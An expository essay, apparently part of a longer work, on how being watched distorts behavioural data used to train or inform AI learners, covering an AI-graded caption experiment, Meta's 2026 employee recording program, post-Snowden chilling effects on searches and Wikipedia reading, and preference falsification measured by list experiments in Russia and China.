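ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, whichever judge the writer had expected. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the writers who expected ChatGPT, 6.05 out of 9 compared with 6.32, while the students slightly preferred those writers' captions, 5.07 to 4.97. But both kinds of grader liked longer captions. Once Almog and colleagues controlled for length, both gave the captions written for ChatGPT lower grades, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation.

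So these people wrote more, but their writing was worse than other writing of the same length. But the AI judge caused the extra length, so controlling for length removes the credit they earned by giving more detail. An employer who cared only about the students' overall grades would have had no reason to complain.

Almog and colleagues suspect that the other writers kept their captions short because they expected a human to prefer concise ones. If so, they were wrong, since an extra 100 characters raised the students' grades by about 1 point and ChatGPT's by only half a point. A learner that used the real grading rules to infer how much detail people naturally give would assume that writers had padded their captions most for the human judge. It would then lower its estimate for that group, which had already written less, widening the gap between the two groups.

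Pasting causes a different problem, because pasted text may not express the writer's own views. A system that learned what people find interesting from these captions would be learning partly from other AI systems, and more so when people expected an AI judge. Almog and colleagues found that pasting accounted for the difference in time spent, but not for most of the other effects. The difference in pasting depends on a few people, since 26 of the 208 participants pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds.

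Asking writers whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT wasn't very reliable. Only 13 participants said they had. When the researchers offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would. Those 29 included only half of the participants who pasted the most.

The writers' motives may go beyond the bonus. On a five-point scale of how happy a high grade would make them, writers averaged 4.41 when the grader was a human and 4.09 when it was ChatGPT. Perhaps people write more carefully for someone whose approval they value.

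### Meta's recordings of its employees

The caption writers kept an $8 fee whatever happened. Employees have much more to lose, because an employer that records them all day also controls their pay and can dismiss them. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to collect training data for AI. It planned to start laying off 10 percent of its global workforce the following month.

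Monitoring at work is much older than AI. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* describes supervisors timing Henry Ford's factory workers with stopwatches in 1913. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 96 percent of US firms with remote staff used monitoring software. Employers have usually monitored people to manage them, but Meta wanted examples to train an AI.

According to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, software for Meta's Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work-related apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that AI agents "need real examples of how people actually use" computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus. He also said that Meta would use the data only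 to train models and not to assess anyone's performance.

Few people have a reason to hide how they use a dropdown menu, so observer effects might matter little for that purpose. But the day before, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had described a wider ambition for agents to do most of the work and "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". Stone acknowledged that the recordings would be part of the data for this effort. An employee's corrections are evidence of what she wants from an agent. But if she suspects that her manager will see them, she may correct trivial mistakes to look diligent, or leave a serious one alone because her manager favors the agent.

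The promise about performance reviews would prevent this only if employees believed it, and they had no way to check how Meta used the data. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that Bosworth told them there was "no option to opt out" on a work laptop.

In May, protesters put up flyers in meeting rooms and bathrooms and on vending machines, asking employees whether they wanted to work at an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". A petition against the program had more than 1,500 signatures by early June, according to The Next Web. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 1,800. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements.

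Meta made concessions on June 2, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, according to Reuters (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*). The software had also been draining batteries and increasing employees' home internet usage, and Meta said it had reduced the battery drain.

On June 22, Meta suspended the program after an employee reported that people across the company could access the collected data, which included private conversations. Quartz (2026) reports that recording continued for some users that afternoon. The program was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said participation would be optional if the program returned, but hadn't said whether it had trained any model on the data.

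### Whether employees worked differently

The press reports show that many employees objected to the recording, but they contain no evidence that it changed how employees typed, clicked or wrote to one another. An employee can sign a petition and still work as before, especially with a deadline to meet.

Research on other workplaces makes some change in behavior at Meta plausible. Almog and colleagues cite a field experiment in call centers, published in 2002, which found that workers may respond strategically to monitoring. They also cite a study of professional tennis, which found that introducing AI review changed how many mistakes umpires made and which kinds. Neither study involved an employer recording people to train an AI, so we can't use them to estimate how large any change at Meta was.

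Meta didn't use the software in Europe, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, so it could have looked for effects of the recording by comparing US and European employees before and after April. It would have needed a measure that existed in both places before the program began, such as the number of messages people sent or how often they corrected an agent. But the layoffs and a far-reaching reorganization happened at about the same time. If these affected the two continents differently, the comparison would mix their effects with those of the recording.

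The leak may also make employees who had trusted Meta's safeguards more careful if the company starts recording again, even if the new safeguards are better. Before June, employees who kept private matters off their work laptops were guarding against an exposure that might never happen. Those who had trusted the safeguards then learned that other people at the company could read their conversations.

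### What a pause button leaves out

A pause button protects employees' privacy, but it biases the record even if they behave naturally whenever the software is running. Suppose 30 of every 100 hours of work are sensitive, and employees pause the recording for 20 of them. The record then contains 70 ordinary hours and 10 sensitive ones, so sensitive work makes up 12.5 percent of it instead of 30 percent. In general, if a share s of the work is sensitive and employees pause for a share p of that work, its share of the record is

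s · (1 − p) / (1 − s · p)

An agent trained on this record would have too few examples of sensitive work. Meta could correct the proportion by counting each recorded sensitive hour three times, but only if it knew that the missing hours were sensitive. A log of pauses shows only that 20 hours are missing, and some employees might have paused to save their battery. If all 20 hours were ordinary work, the true share of sensitive work would be 10 percent. Without further information, Meta would know only that the share was between 10 and 30 percent.

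Giving extra weight to the recorded hours of sensitive work also assumes that they resemble the missing hours, which is unlikely. Suppose half of the employees who send medical forms pause the recording first and check the recipient's address twice, while the other half check once and don't pause. Every recorded example then shows someone checking once, and an agent that learned from the record would infer that employees consider one check enough. Reweighting can't fix this, because the record contains no examples of employees checking twice.

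An employee who values her privacy as Alice does may also worry that frequent pauses make her look as if she has something to hide. heise online's *After protests* reports that recording resumed automatically after a pause, so a long private task would require several. She might use her own phone instead, much as Bosworth suggested when he advised employees not to check personal email on their work laptops. That would leave no gap in the log, so Meta would underestimate how much was missing.

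Still, a learner may be better off if people can pause the monitoring, because logged pauses at least show how much is missing from the record. If people can't pause, they may do sensitive work differently because they are being monitored, and the record won't show which hours were affected.

If the whole program were optional, the data would depend on which employees took part instead of which hours were recorded. Employees who signed the petition would presumably decline, so an agent meant to work for everyone would learn how to handle private information mainly from those who worry less about it.

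## Searching and reading after the Snowden disclosures

On June 6, 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began reporting on classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a program through which the NSA obtained data from nine technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Google had been part of PRISM since January 2009, but few people had known how far the surveillance went. In a Pew survey the following year, 87 percent of US adults said they had heard at least a little about the government collecting phone and internet communications.

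The disclosures were a natural experiment because researchers didn't arrange them and they changed many people's beliefs on a known date. The press reports about Meta's recordings couldn't show whether employees worked differently afterwards, but Google and Wikipedia had counts of what people searched for and read before and after June 6.

Legal scholars lacked evidence of this kind for decades. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, recalls that Frederick Schauer, who wrote the classic account of chilling effects in 1978, thought its assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable". Nobody can observe what people would have read or said without the surveillance. In February 2013, four months before the leak, the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance and described the plaintiffs' chilled behavior as a self-inflicted injury.

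### Google searches in 11 countries

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, collected weekly Google data on 282 search terms throughout 2013, covering the US and its ten largest trading partners. Nearly half the terms came from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Most of the others were terms that volunteers considered embarrassing, and 50 were among Google's top searches of the year. Almost 6,000 online workers then rated one term each from 1 to 5. "Pipe bomb" scored 4 for how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government, and "agriculture" scored 1.05.

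Searches also change with the seasons and the news, so comparing sensitive searches before and after June 6 isn't enough. The usual remedy is a method called difference-in-differences. It measures the change in sensitive searches, measures the change in other searches over the same period, and subtracts the second from the first. With invented numbers on Google's index, which scales the popularity of searches from 0 to 100, it works like this:

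| | Before June 6 | After June 6 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive searches | 15 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| Other searches | 12 | 12.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −2 |

The estimate of −2 is the effect of the disclosures only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier periods, but they can't observe how the groups would have changed without the disclosures.

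Marthews and Tucker do the same subtraction for all terms, countries and weeks at once by fitting an equation:

search volume = β · (sensitivity × after June 6) + term + country + week + error

The "term" part accounts for "flu" being more popular than "nerve agent" throughout the year, the "country" part for differences between countries, and the "week" part for anything that raises or lowers all searches in a given week. The coefficient β is the extra change in sensitive searches after June 6 that these parts don't account for.

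| Terms with an above-average rating for | All 11 countries | US | Other ten countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trouble with the US government | −2.07 | −3.28 | −1.95 |
| Trouble with a friend | −0.43 | +0.35 (not significant) | −0.51 |

The paper estimates that government-sensitive searches fell by roughly 10 percent. An estimate of −2.07 would be about 16 percent of the average index value of 13.3, but part of it reflects a slight rise in the other searches. A year earlier, Tucker had given a figure of about 5 percent for the US in a note that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. She also said she had expected no effect, while her coauthor, who runs an advocacy group, had thought there might be one.

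StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described a "small but definite change" in Americans' searches for forbidden words. Some people on Twitter reported that Americans had stopped searching for these words, which the article called a wild exaggeration.

### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney studied 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the terrorism keywords on the same government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "eco-terrorism". The articles received over 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views were about 19 percent lower after June 2013 than before.

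To separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend, Penney fitted one line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

views = β₀ + β₁ · month + β₂ · after June 2013 + β₃ · months since June 2013

Here β₂ is the size of the sudden drop, and β₃ is the change in the monthly trend. For the 30 articles in his final analysis, chosen mainly because raters found them the most privacy-sensitive, views dropped by 26 percent in June 2013. The monthly trend fell by about 38,000 views, from a gain of 26,000 to a loss of 12,000.

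This design has no comparison group built in, so Penney ran the same analysis on other articles. He also points out that views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped 15 percent that June, which leaves 11 percentage points for the disclosures to explain. That figure depends heavily on the comparison:

| Compared with | Its drop in June 2013 | Extra drop for terrorism articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
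| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| Domestic security articles, such as "Department of Homeland Security" | 19% | 7 points |
| The same, allowing for the similarity of neighboring months | 7% | 18 points |
| Infrastructure articles, such as "Bridge" | 2% | 24 points |

(In the third row, the terrorism articles' own drop is 25 percent instead of 26.) Penney treats the drops for security and infrastructure articles as no effect because neither is statistically significant. But a drop that can't be statistically distinguished from zero may still be large enough to matter when subtracted from the terrorism articles' drop. The terrorism articles did worse in every comparison, so some extra decline is likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

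### News, wars and the choice of topics

The news is the most obvious rival explanation. In April 2013, seven weeks before the first Snowden stories, two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. People probably looked up bombs and terrorism more than usual that spring, and their interest would have faded by summer even if Snowden had leaked nothing. Comparing "pipe bomb" with "agriculture" doesn't rule this out, because the bombing raised interest in only the first.

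Marthews and Tucker partly address this. Their US estimate was close to the full-year estimate when they used only the five weeks on either side of June 6, which excludes the first two weeks after the bombing. They also repeated the analysis with a false date in June 2012 and found no effect, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. A passing interest in the bombing could explain a June drop on Wikipedia, but not a decline that continued into 2014.

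Another of Marthews and Tucker's checks is less useful than it looks. They controlled for the number of news stories about Snowden and the NSA in each country and week, and their estimates for sensitive searches stayed the same to three decimal places. This was bound to happen, because the number of stories is the same for every search term in a given country and week and so can't explain why some terms fell more than others.

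Their choice of comparison terms may also exaggerate the effect. The list of top searches for 2013 includes "royal baby" and "government shutdown", which became popular that July and October. Searches for terms selected this way tend to rise after June for reasons unrelated to surveillance. Subtracting that rise makes searches for the sensitive terms appear to fall further. Testing a false date in 2012 can't reveal this bias, because Google compiled the list from the top searches of 2013. Comparing terms within the government's list, such as "pipe bomb" and "coast guard", would be more convincing.

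Both studies rely on a Homeland Security list that most people have never seen. The authors use it only as a source of topics, which they check with raters, but the ratings are low. In the Google study, only four of the list's terms scored above 3 for trouble with the government. The average across all terms was 1.55, so "food poisoning", at 1.60, was above average. Including such terms among the sensitive ones probably makes the estimated effect smaller, since few people would be afraid to search for them.

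In Penney's study, war had an even larger effect than surveillance. The article on Hamas usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 929,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting. Penney reports results with and without this article. With it, the sudden drop for the full set is over 30 percent, and the trend doesn't change significantly. Without it, the drop is just under 25 percent, and the trend turns downward. The sudden drop therefore appears in both versions, but the lasting decline appears only when the Hamas article is excluded.

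### How long the effect lasted

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found that Americans soon lost interest in privacy. Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing, visits to web pages and the use of privacy tools up to January 2014. The share of Bing users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the disclosures, while the share searching for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day of his birth. Use of Tor, a system that hides which websites a person visits, rose by up to 10 percent, but only between the third and fifth weeks.

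Preibusch measured how many people looked for information about privacy or tried to protect it, while Penney and the Google study measured how many avoided sensitive topics. Someone can stop reading about dirty bombs without searching for "privacy" or installing Tor. Avoiding an article is also much easier than learning to use an anonymity tool, so a small increase in Tor use doesn't rule out a larger increase in avoidance.

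Still, if people soon stopped thinking about surveillance, it's less plausible that fear of it kept reducing their reading for more than a year. Habit might explain why the decline lasted, just as it may explain why Treiman's players kept rejecting unfair offers after the AI training ended. Penney's data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether the decline was permanent.

### Fear of punishment or pressure to conform

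Researchers also disagree about why chilling effects occur. In Schauer's account, people avoid lawful activities because they fear prosecution and don't trust the legal system to recognize their innocence. The legal scholar Daniel Solove adds other risks, such as records being leaked or people being labeled deviant. Penney favors Solove's account because there was no evidence that anyone had been prosecuted for reading Wikipedia.

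Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025) presents a "conformity theory" that emphasizes social norms over the threat of punishment. On this view, people who feel watched move toward what others consider normal. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) quotes Penney as saying that people's tendency to hold back when they perceive a threat is "deeply ingrained in our psychology through evolutionary processes".

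The theories predict different gaps in the record. If people fear legal harm, they should avoid topics that could look like evidence of a crime, such as pipe bombs, but still look up eating disorders. The effect should also be strongest where the government can punish them. If people want to conform, they should avoid any topic that might make them look strange, even a legal one, and look up more conventional topics instead.

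In the US, the Google results fit the legal account better, because searches that might cause trouble with the government fell, while those that might cause trouble with a friend didn't. In the other countries, both kinds of searches fell, which looks more like conformity. The US government has less power over people abroad, and government-sensitive searches did fall less there.

The low ratings for trouble with the government are some evidence against the legal account, although even a small chance of prison can deter people. Penney's 415 raters also gave low ratings for trouble, but they gave a higher rating when he asked whether they would avoid the topics if they knew the government was monitoring people online. He takes this as support for a broader account than fear of prosecution. But the average for that question was only 2.62 on a scale from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"),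 so the raters leaned toward not avoiding the topics.

An earlier experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert is evidence against a strong pressure to conform. They found that the risk of having embarrassing behavior exposed online had little effect on what participants did. But participants chose whether to accept that risk, and those who accepted it may have planned to behave conventionally anyway.

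Penney suggests that views of the Hamas article jumped because interest in the war outweighed people's fear, or because the war brought in readers who worried less about surveillance. Another possible explanation, based on conformity theory, is that reading about Hamas doesn't make anyone look unusual when millions of others are doing the same.

Conformity would also make the difference-in-differences estimate exaggerate the drop in sensitive searches. Suppose people make 100 sensitive searches and 100 ordinary ones, and after the disclosures they replace 10 of the sensitive searches with ordinary ones. Sensitive searches fall by 10 and ordinary ones rise by 10, so the estimate is −20, twice the number of sensitive searches that disappeared. A learner that added back 20 sensitive searches would overcorrect by 10.

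### Correcting a total without correcting a person

A naive learner using Wikipedia's page counts would conclude that people lost interest in terrorism in June 2013 and suddenly became fascinated by Hamas in July 2014. The second conclusion is probably right, but the first may be mostly wrong, and the learner can't tell from page counts alone which drops come from fear.

Difference-in-differences can correct the total number of views. Suppose 1,000 readers would each open 10 sensitive articles a year if they weren't worried about surveillance, for a total of 10,000, but they open only 9,000. If the method correctly estimates that fear reduced views by 10 percent, the learner can divide 9,000 by 0.9 to recover the 10,000.

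However, this doesn't tell the learner what any particular reader wants. If every reader skips one article in 10, dividing each person's count by 0.9 gives the right answer. But if 100 readers stop completely and the other 900 change nothing, the same correction assigns 11.1 articles to each of the 900, who wanted 10, and leaves the 100 who were afraid at zero, even though their records are the most misleading.

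Data that followed the same people over time would help more, since it would show who stopped reading in June 2013. The learner would still have to separate those who were afraid from those who had finished a school project on terrorism. The data also would not identify people who were already avoiding these topics. Tucker writes in her note that some Google users might have taken government surveillance into account before 2013. If so, the disclosures would not have changed their behavior, and the difference-in-differences estimate would leave out the earlier chilling effect.

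Some of the missing reading may also have moved elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker note that DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. This suggests that few people moved all their searches there, but some may have moved only the sensitive ones, looking up "nerve agent" on DuckDuckGo and everything else on Google. Sensitive searches are a small share of the total, so DuckDuckGo could have absorbed many of them despite its size, and Google's records would then show a decline even if people's interest had not changed.

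### Questions to a chatbot

The same method would work for AI chatbots if users learned on a known date that their conversations could be stored or disclosed, for example because a court had ordered a company to hand them over. Researchers could compare questions about health or crime with questions about cooking, before and after the news.

But counting conversations by topic would miss part of the effect. A Wikipedia reader can only open an article or not, while someone using a chatbot can also change what she says. She might ask about a friend's depression when she means her own, or ask which medicines are safe without mentioning that she is pregnant. The number of health questions would stay the same, so a difference-in-differences analysis of that number would show no chilling effect. A system that learned from these conversations would be wrong about her, and it might recommend a medicine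 that she shouldn't take.

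## Opinion surveys under authoritarian rule

People who fear surveillance can skip a sensitive article, but it is harder for them to avoid an interviewer's question about their government, because even refusing to answer may look disloyal. Surveys in China routinely find that over 90 percent of respondents say they support the government. Many of them probably mean it, but it is hard to tell how many.

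Timur Kuran, the economist who named preference falsification, argues that saying actions reveal preferences can mean two things. In *Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 2008), he gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. She reveals that she would rather riot than not, which is a truism. It doesn't follow that she wants a different government, because she may have joined only to stay on good terms with her neighbors.

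### Why popular governments can fall suddenly

In September 1977, a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability. The Shah fled 16 months later. Even his main opponent, Ayatollah Khomeini, had told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains why revolutions surprise people by giving each person two preferences. Her private preference is what she would express in a secret ballot, and her public preference is what she shows other people. When she chooses her public preference, she weighs her reputation against her integrity. The government and the opposition each reward their supporters more as their side grows, but saying what she doesn't believe is unpleasant. Her choice ignores how much she would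 like a new government, because her own stance hardly affects whether she gets one.

In a simple version of the model, x is her private preference, from 0 for the government to 1 for the opposition, and S is the share of people who openly oppose the government. Her two options are worth

Support the government: (1 − S) + (1 − x)

Support the opposition: S + x

The first term in each line is reputation and the second is integrity. She switches to the opposition once S reaches her threshold, 1 − x. If her private preference x is 0.7, she publicly supports the government until 30 percent of people openly oppose it.

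Suppose a society has ten people:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private preference | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Open opponents needed before she joins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At first nobody protests, because even A and B are each waiting for one other person to do so. Then A retires and no longer has a job to lose, so her threshold falls to zero and she protests. B joins her, two protesters are enough for C, three are enough for D, and so on until all ten are protesting.

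Nobody's private preference has changed. Five people still prefer the opposition, four prefer the government and one is indifferent, but a naive learner would have inferred unanimous support for the government one week and unanimous opposition the next. The four government supporters are now hiding their views. Kuran suggests that this is why the leaders of revolutionary governments, remembering how quickly the last government lost its support, repress even people who risked their lives for the revolution.

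If C's private preference had been 0.7 instead of 0.8, the protest would have stopped at two people. The two societies look identical until A retires, and their average private preferences are almost the same, at 0.54 and 0.53. To predict the outcome, an observer would need to know everyone's threshold.

Discontent alone may not start a revolution. In several of Kuran's examples, even the angriest people stay silent as long as the opposition seems negligible. But a change in expectations can be enough. If a credible poll convinced all ten people that one in ten would openly oppose the government, A and B would do so even if no one had retired. Governments therefore have a reason to prevent accurate polls. According to *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang, 2016), researchers in China must register political surveys with the authorities, and some topics are forbidden.

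Kuran's theory is hard to test on history alone. A stable government might have sincere supporters or frightened ones, and after it falls, almost anyone can find grievances that seem to explain why. Testing the theory requires evidence about private opinion from before the fall.

### Counting answers instead of giving them

A list experiment lets people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Respondents in the first group see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. Those in the second group see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the president." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the difference of 0.6 implies that 60 percent support the president. If 80 percent say they support him when asked directly,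 the estimate of falsification is 20 percentage points.

*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a classic American example in which researchers asked Southerners how many items on a list would make them angry. The average was 1.95 for the short list and 2.37 for the same list plus a black family moving in next door, which implies that the move would have angered 42 percent of them.

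Hiding individual answers in this way produces a large sampling error, because answers about the harmless statements add noise. Suppose 1,600 people take part, half in each group, and their counts have a standard deviation of 1. The 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points in either direction, compared with 2 points if all 1,600 answer a direct question. A list experiment would need about 40,000 people to be as precise. In the example above, the true gap could easily be 10 points or 30.

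A list experiment also assumes that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that they count honestly. Someone who agrees with nothing on the list may say "one" to be safe, since an answer of zero would reveal that she doesn't support the president. Like randomized response, which uses a chance device to hide each answer, a list experiment estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement without showing which individuals are hiding their views.

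### Support for Vladimir Putin

In 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, and included Putin on only some of the lists. They estimated his support at about 80 percent, within 10 points of the result of asking directly, and concluded that most of it was sincere (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017).

In the 2015 memo, Frye and his coauthors also consider how wrong this estimate could be. About a third of the people whose list included Putin and three past leaders said they supported exactly one of the four. If all of them were critics who were afraid to say "zero", Putin's support would be 47 percent. Frye and his coauthors find that implausible, because many Russians probably did support Putin and nobody else on the list.

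When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap was much larger. The increase could have meant Russians had become more afraid, since the government had meanwhile arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and many protesters. But *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also tested support for politicians whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie about, including Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate.

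| Survey | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79% and 80% | 8 to 9 |
| March 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% | 19 to 23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% and 48% | 21 to 23 |
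| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Russians are presumably not afraid to admit that they dislike Castro, so the gap for him suggests that people count too few items when a list gets longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. Frye and colleagues therefore think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, although they don't consider the matter settled. They recommend that every such study include a harmless comparison like Castro.

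Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives an estimate of 7 points of falsification in June 2022. But each gap has sampling error, and if the two errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 12 points, so the result is compatible with no falsification or with nearly 20 points of it. The researchers also tried lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level," instead of politicians. The gap was then 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the same subtraction gives −2.

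Navalny's result is harder to explain. In the 2021 surveys shown in the table, the list estimates for the other politicians were all between 60 and 70 percent of the direct figures. If lists reduce everyone's measured support in this proportion, Navalny's true support was about a third, not a fifth, and many of his supporters hid their views. Respondents would then have falsified their views of Navalny without falsifying their views of Putin much, which is possible if they feared being linked to a jailed opponent more than admitting mild dissatisfaction with the president. But the reduction may also differ between politicians, in which case the list estimates can't show how popular any of them is.

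The experiments also don't measure the views of people who refuse to be interviewed. In June 2021, 54 percent of the people the pollsters approached cooperated, compared with 43 percent a year later, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Of every 100 people approached, about 37 said they supported Putin in the first survey and 36 in the second. The number who took part but didn't say they supported him fell from 17 to 7. Critics' refusal to take part could in principle explain all of Putin's 15-point rise. However, cooperation had been almost as low in November 2020, when his rating was only 63 percent, so low cooperation doesn't by itself produce high approval. A real wartime rise seems likely, but its size is less certain than the polls' small margins of error imply.

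### A purge in Shanghai

On September 25, 2006, Chinese television announced that the Communist Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, Shanghai's popular Party secretary, for corruption. Much of the foreign press attributed the dismissal to a power struggle. Interviewers for a national survey happened to be working in Shanghai and spoke to 119 people before the announcement and 281 afterwards.

Jiang and Yang compared two sets of questions. Three asked openly about loyalty, such as whether following the government "can never be wrong". Three were less sensitive and asked how happy people were, whether courts always agree with the government on major cases, and which group had benefited most in the past decade. After the announcement, expressed support in Shanghai rose by up to 35 percent of a standard deviation relative to other provinces. The index built from the less sensitive questions fell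 by 50 to 60 percent of a standard deviation.

Jiang and Yang call the second index "actual support", but it may not measure that. It fell because people became unhappier and more cynical about the courts, and someone who was upset about losing a popular local leader could still support the national government. The index even counts the belief that officials had benefited most as a sign of support, on the reasoning that people who accepted the corruption charges would think worse of officials in general. The study is good evidence that Shanghai's residents were more upset than their declarations of loyalty suggested, but it can't show what share of them lied.

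After the announcement, people expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they could more easily mistake for officials. This is better evidence of fear, because people's private opinions shouldn't depend on who was asking.

The gap between the two indices grew most among the rich, the university-educated, daily internet users and public employees. Jiang and Yang suggest that these groups could find other accounts of the purge and also had a lot to lose. Private-sector employees also became more negative in their answers to the less sensitive questions, but they didn't express more support, perhaps because the state had less control over their careers.

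### How common is falsification?

List experiments in China have found large gaps between what people say when asked directly and what they reveal indirectly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) report support for the Communist Party above 90 percent when they asked directly and between 50 and 70 percent when they used lists. They regard the lower figures as an upper bound on true support. In *Support for government in China*, Hickel collects earlier estimates ranging from 62 percent trust in national leaders to 77 percent support for the central government. However, an experiment within the World Values Survey found a gap of only 4 points.

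If Chinese respondents undercount long lists as much as Russians did, that undercounting could explain most of a 20-to-40-point gap. If they don't, preference falsification is far more common in China than in Russia. Either way, most of these estimates still show majority support.

Researchers can also look for questions that people avoid. One measure, using the World Values Survey, is the share of people who don't answer questions about their government, democracy and human rights, minus the share who don't answer harmless questions, such as how satisfied they are with life. The difference averages 2.2 percentage points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies. China's is among the highest, but most authoritarian countries are within the normal range for democracies. This suggests that most people in those countries don't find the questions very threatening.

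Fear can make people skip a question or lie in answering it, and it may increase one while reducing the other. Suppose a country has 100 critics of the government. If they aren't afraid, they all answer honestly. If they are somewhat afraid, 20 might skip the question. If they are terrified, they might all praise the government, because even "don't know" looks suspicious. A low rate of missing answers could therefore mean that critics are unafraid or that they are terrified. The harshest governments don't allow such surveys, so they are missing from the comparison.

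Skipping sensitive questions and falsifying answers also seem to occur in different groups. In China, people who are less educated, registered in rural areas or outside the Party skip sensitive questions more often, while Jiang and Yang found the most falsification among the educated and well connected. People with careers to protect may have more reason to declare their loyalty than to stay silent. Some less educated people may also skip questions because they don't know what to answer, although subtracting the rate at which they skip harmless questions is meant to allow for that.

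Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, write that falsification "may be more limited than commonly assumed". They cite the World Values Survey comparison and the 2023 Russian study, neither of which can rule out substantial falsification. Their paper is about measuring repression that governments hide, and its argument gives another reason not to assume that survey answers are sincere. A government that can conceal repression more easily may repress more people while the public sees less of it. And if the threat of punishment keeps everyone quiet, the government has nobody to punish, so a learner that used arrest counts to estimate how much people had to fear could get its lowest estimate where fear was most effective.

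Titova and colleagues estimate total repression from what the public can see and from opinion polls about the opposition. Their index runs up to 1:

R = 1 − [(q − q′) / (1 − q)] · (share of days with visible repression)

Here q is approval of the opposition at the start of a month and q′ is approval at the end. Titova and colleagues find that R stayed near its maximum in Russia from 2020 to 2025, although visible repression increased. But the formula gives high values whenever approval changes little. In a month with visible repression on 40 percent of days, R is 0.99 if approval falls from 30 to 28 percent, and still 0.94 if it falls to 20 percent. Approval may change little in the polls partly because people are afraid to say what they think of the opposition, and the pollster used in the study has ties to the government. Titova and colleagues present the Russian figures only as a proof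 of concept.

### When power changes what people want

Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, but living under the same regime for decades may change them, and then even an honest answer would reflect the regime's influence. Frye and his coauthors acknowledge in their 2015 memo that support for Putin may be sincere and still result partly from biased media. Hiding an opinion also takes effort, which people can avoid by coming to believe what they say.

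The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a related process in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Elster called a preference adaptive when a person has unconsciously adjusted it to fit what she can get. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning by experience that one doesn't like something.

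Amartya Sen argued against measuring people's welfare by their satisfaction. People who have been poor or subordinate all their lives may learn to want little and complain little, so their deprivation barely shows in what they say they want. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect less, not because they were healthier.

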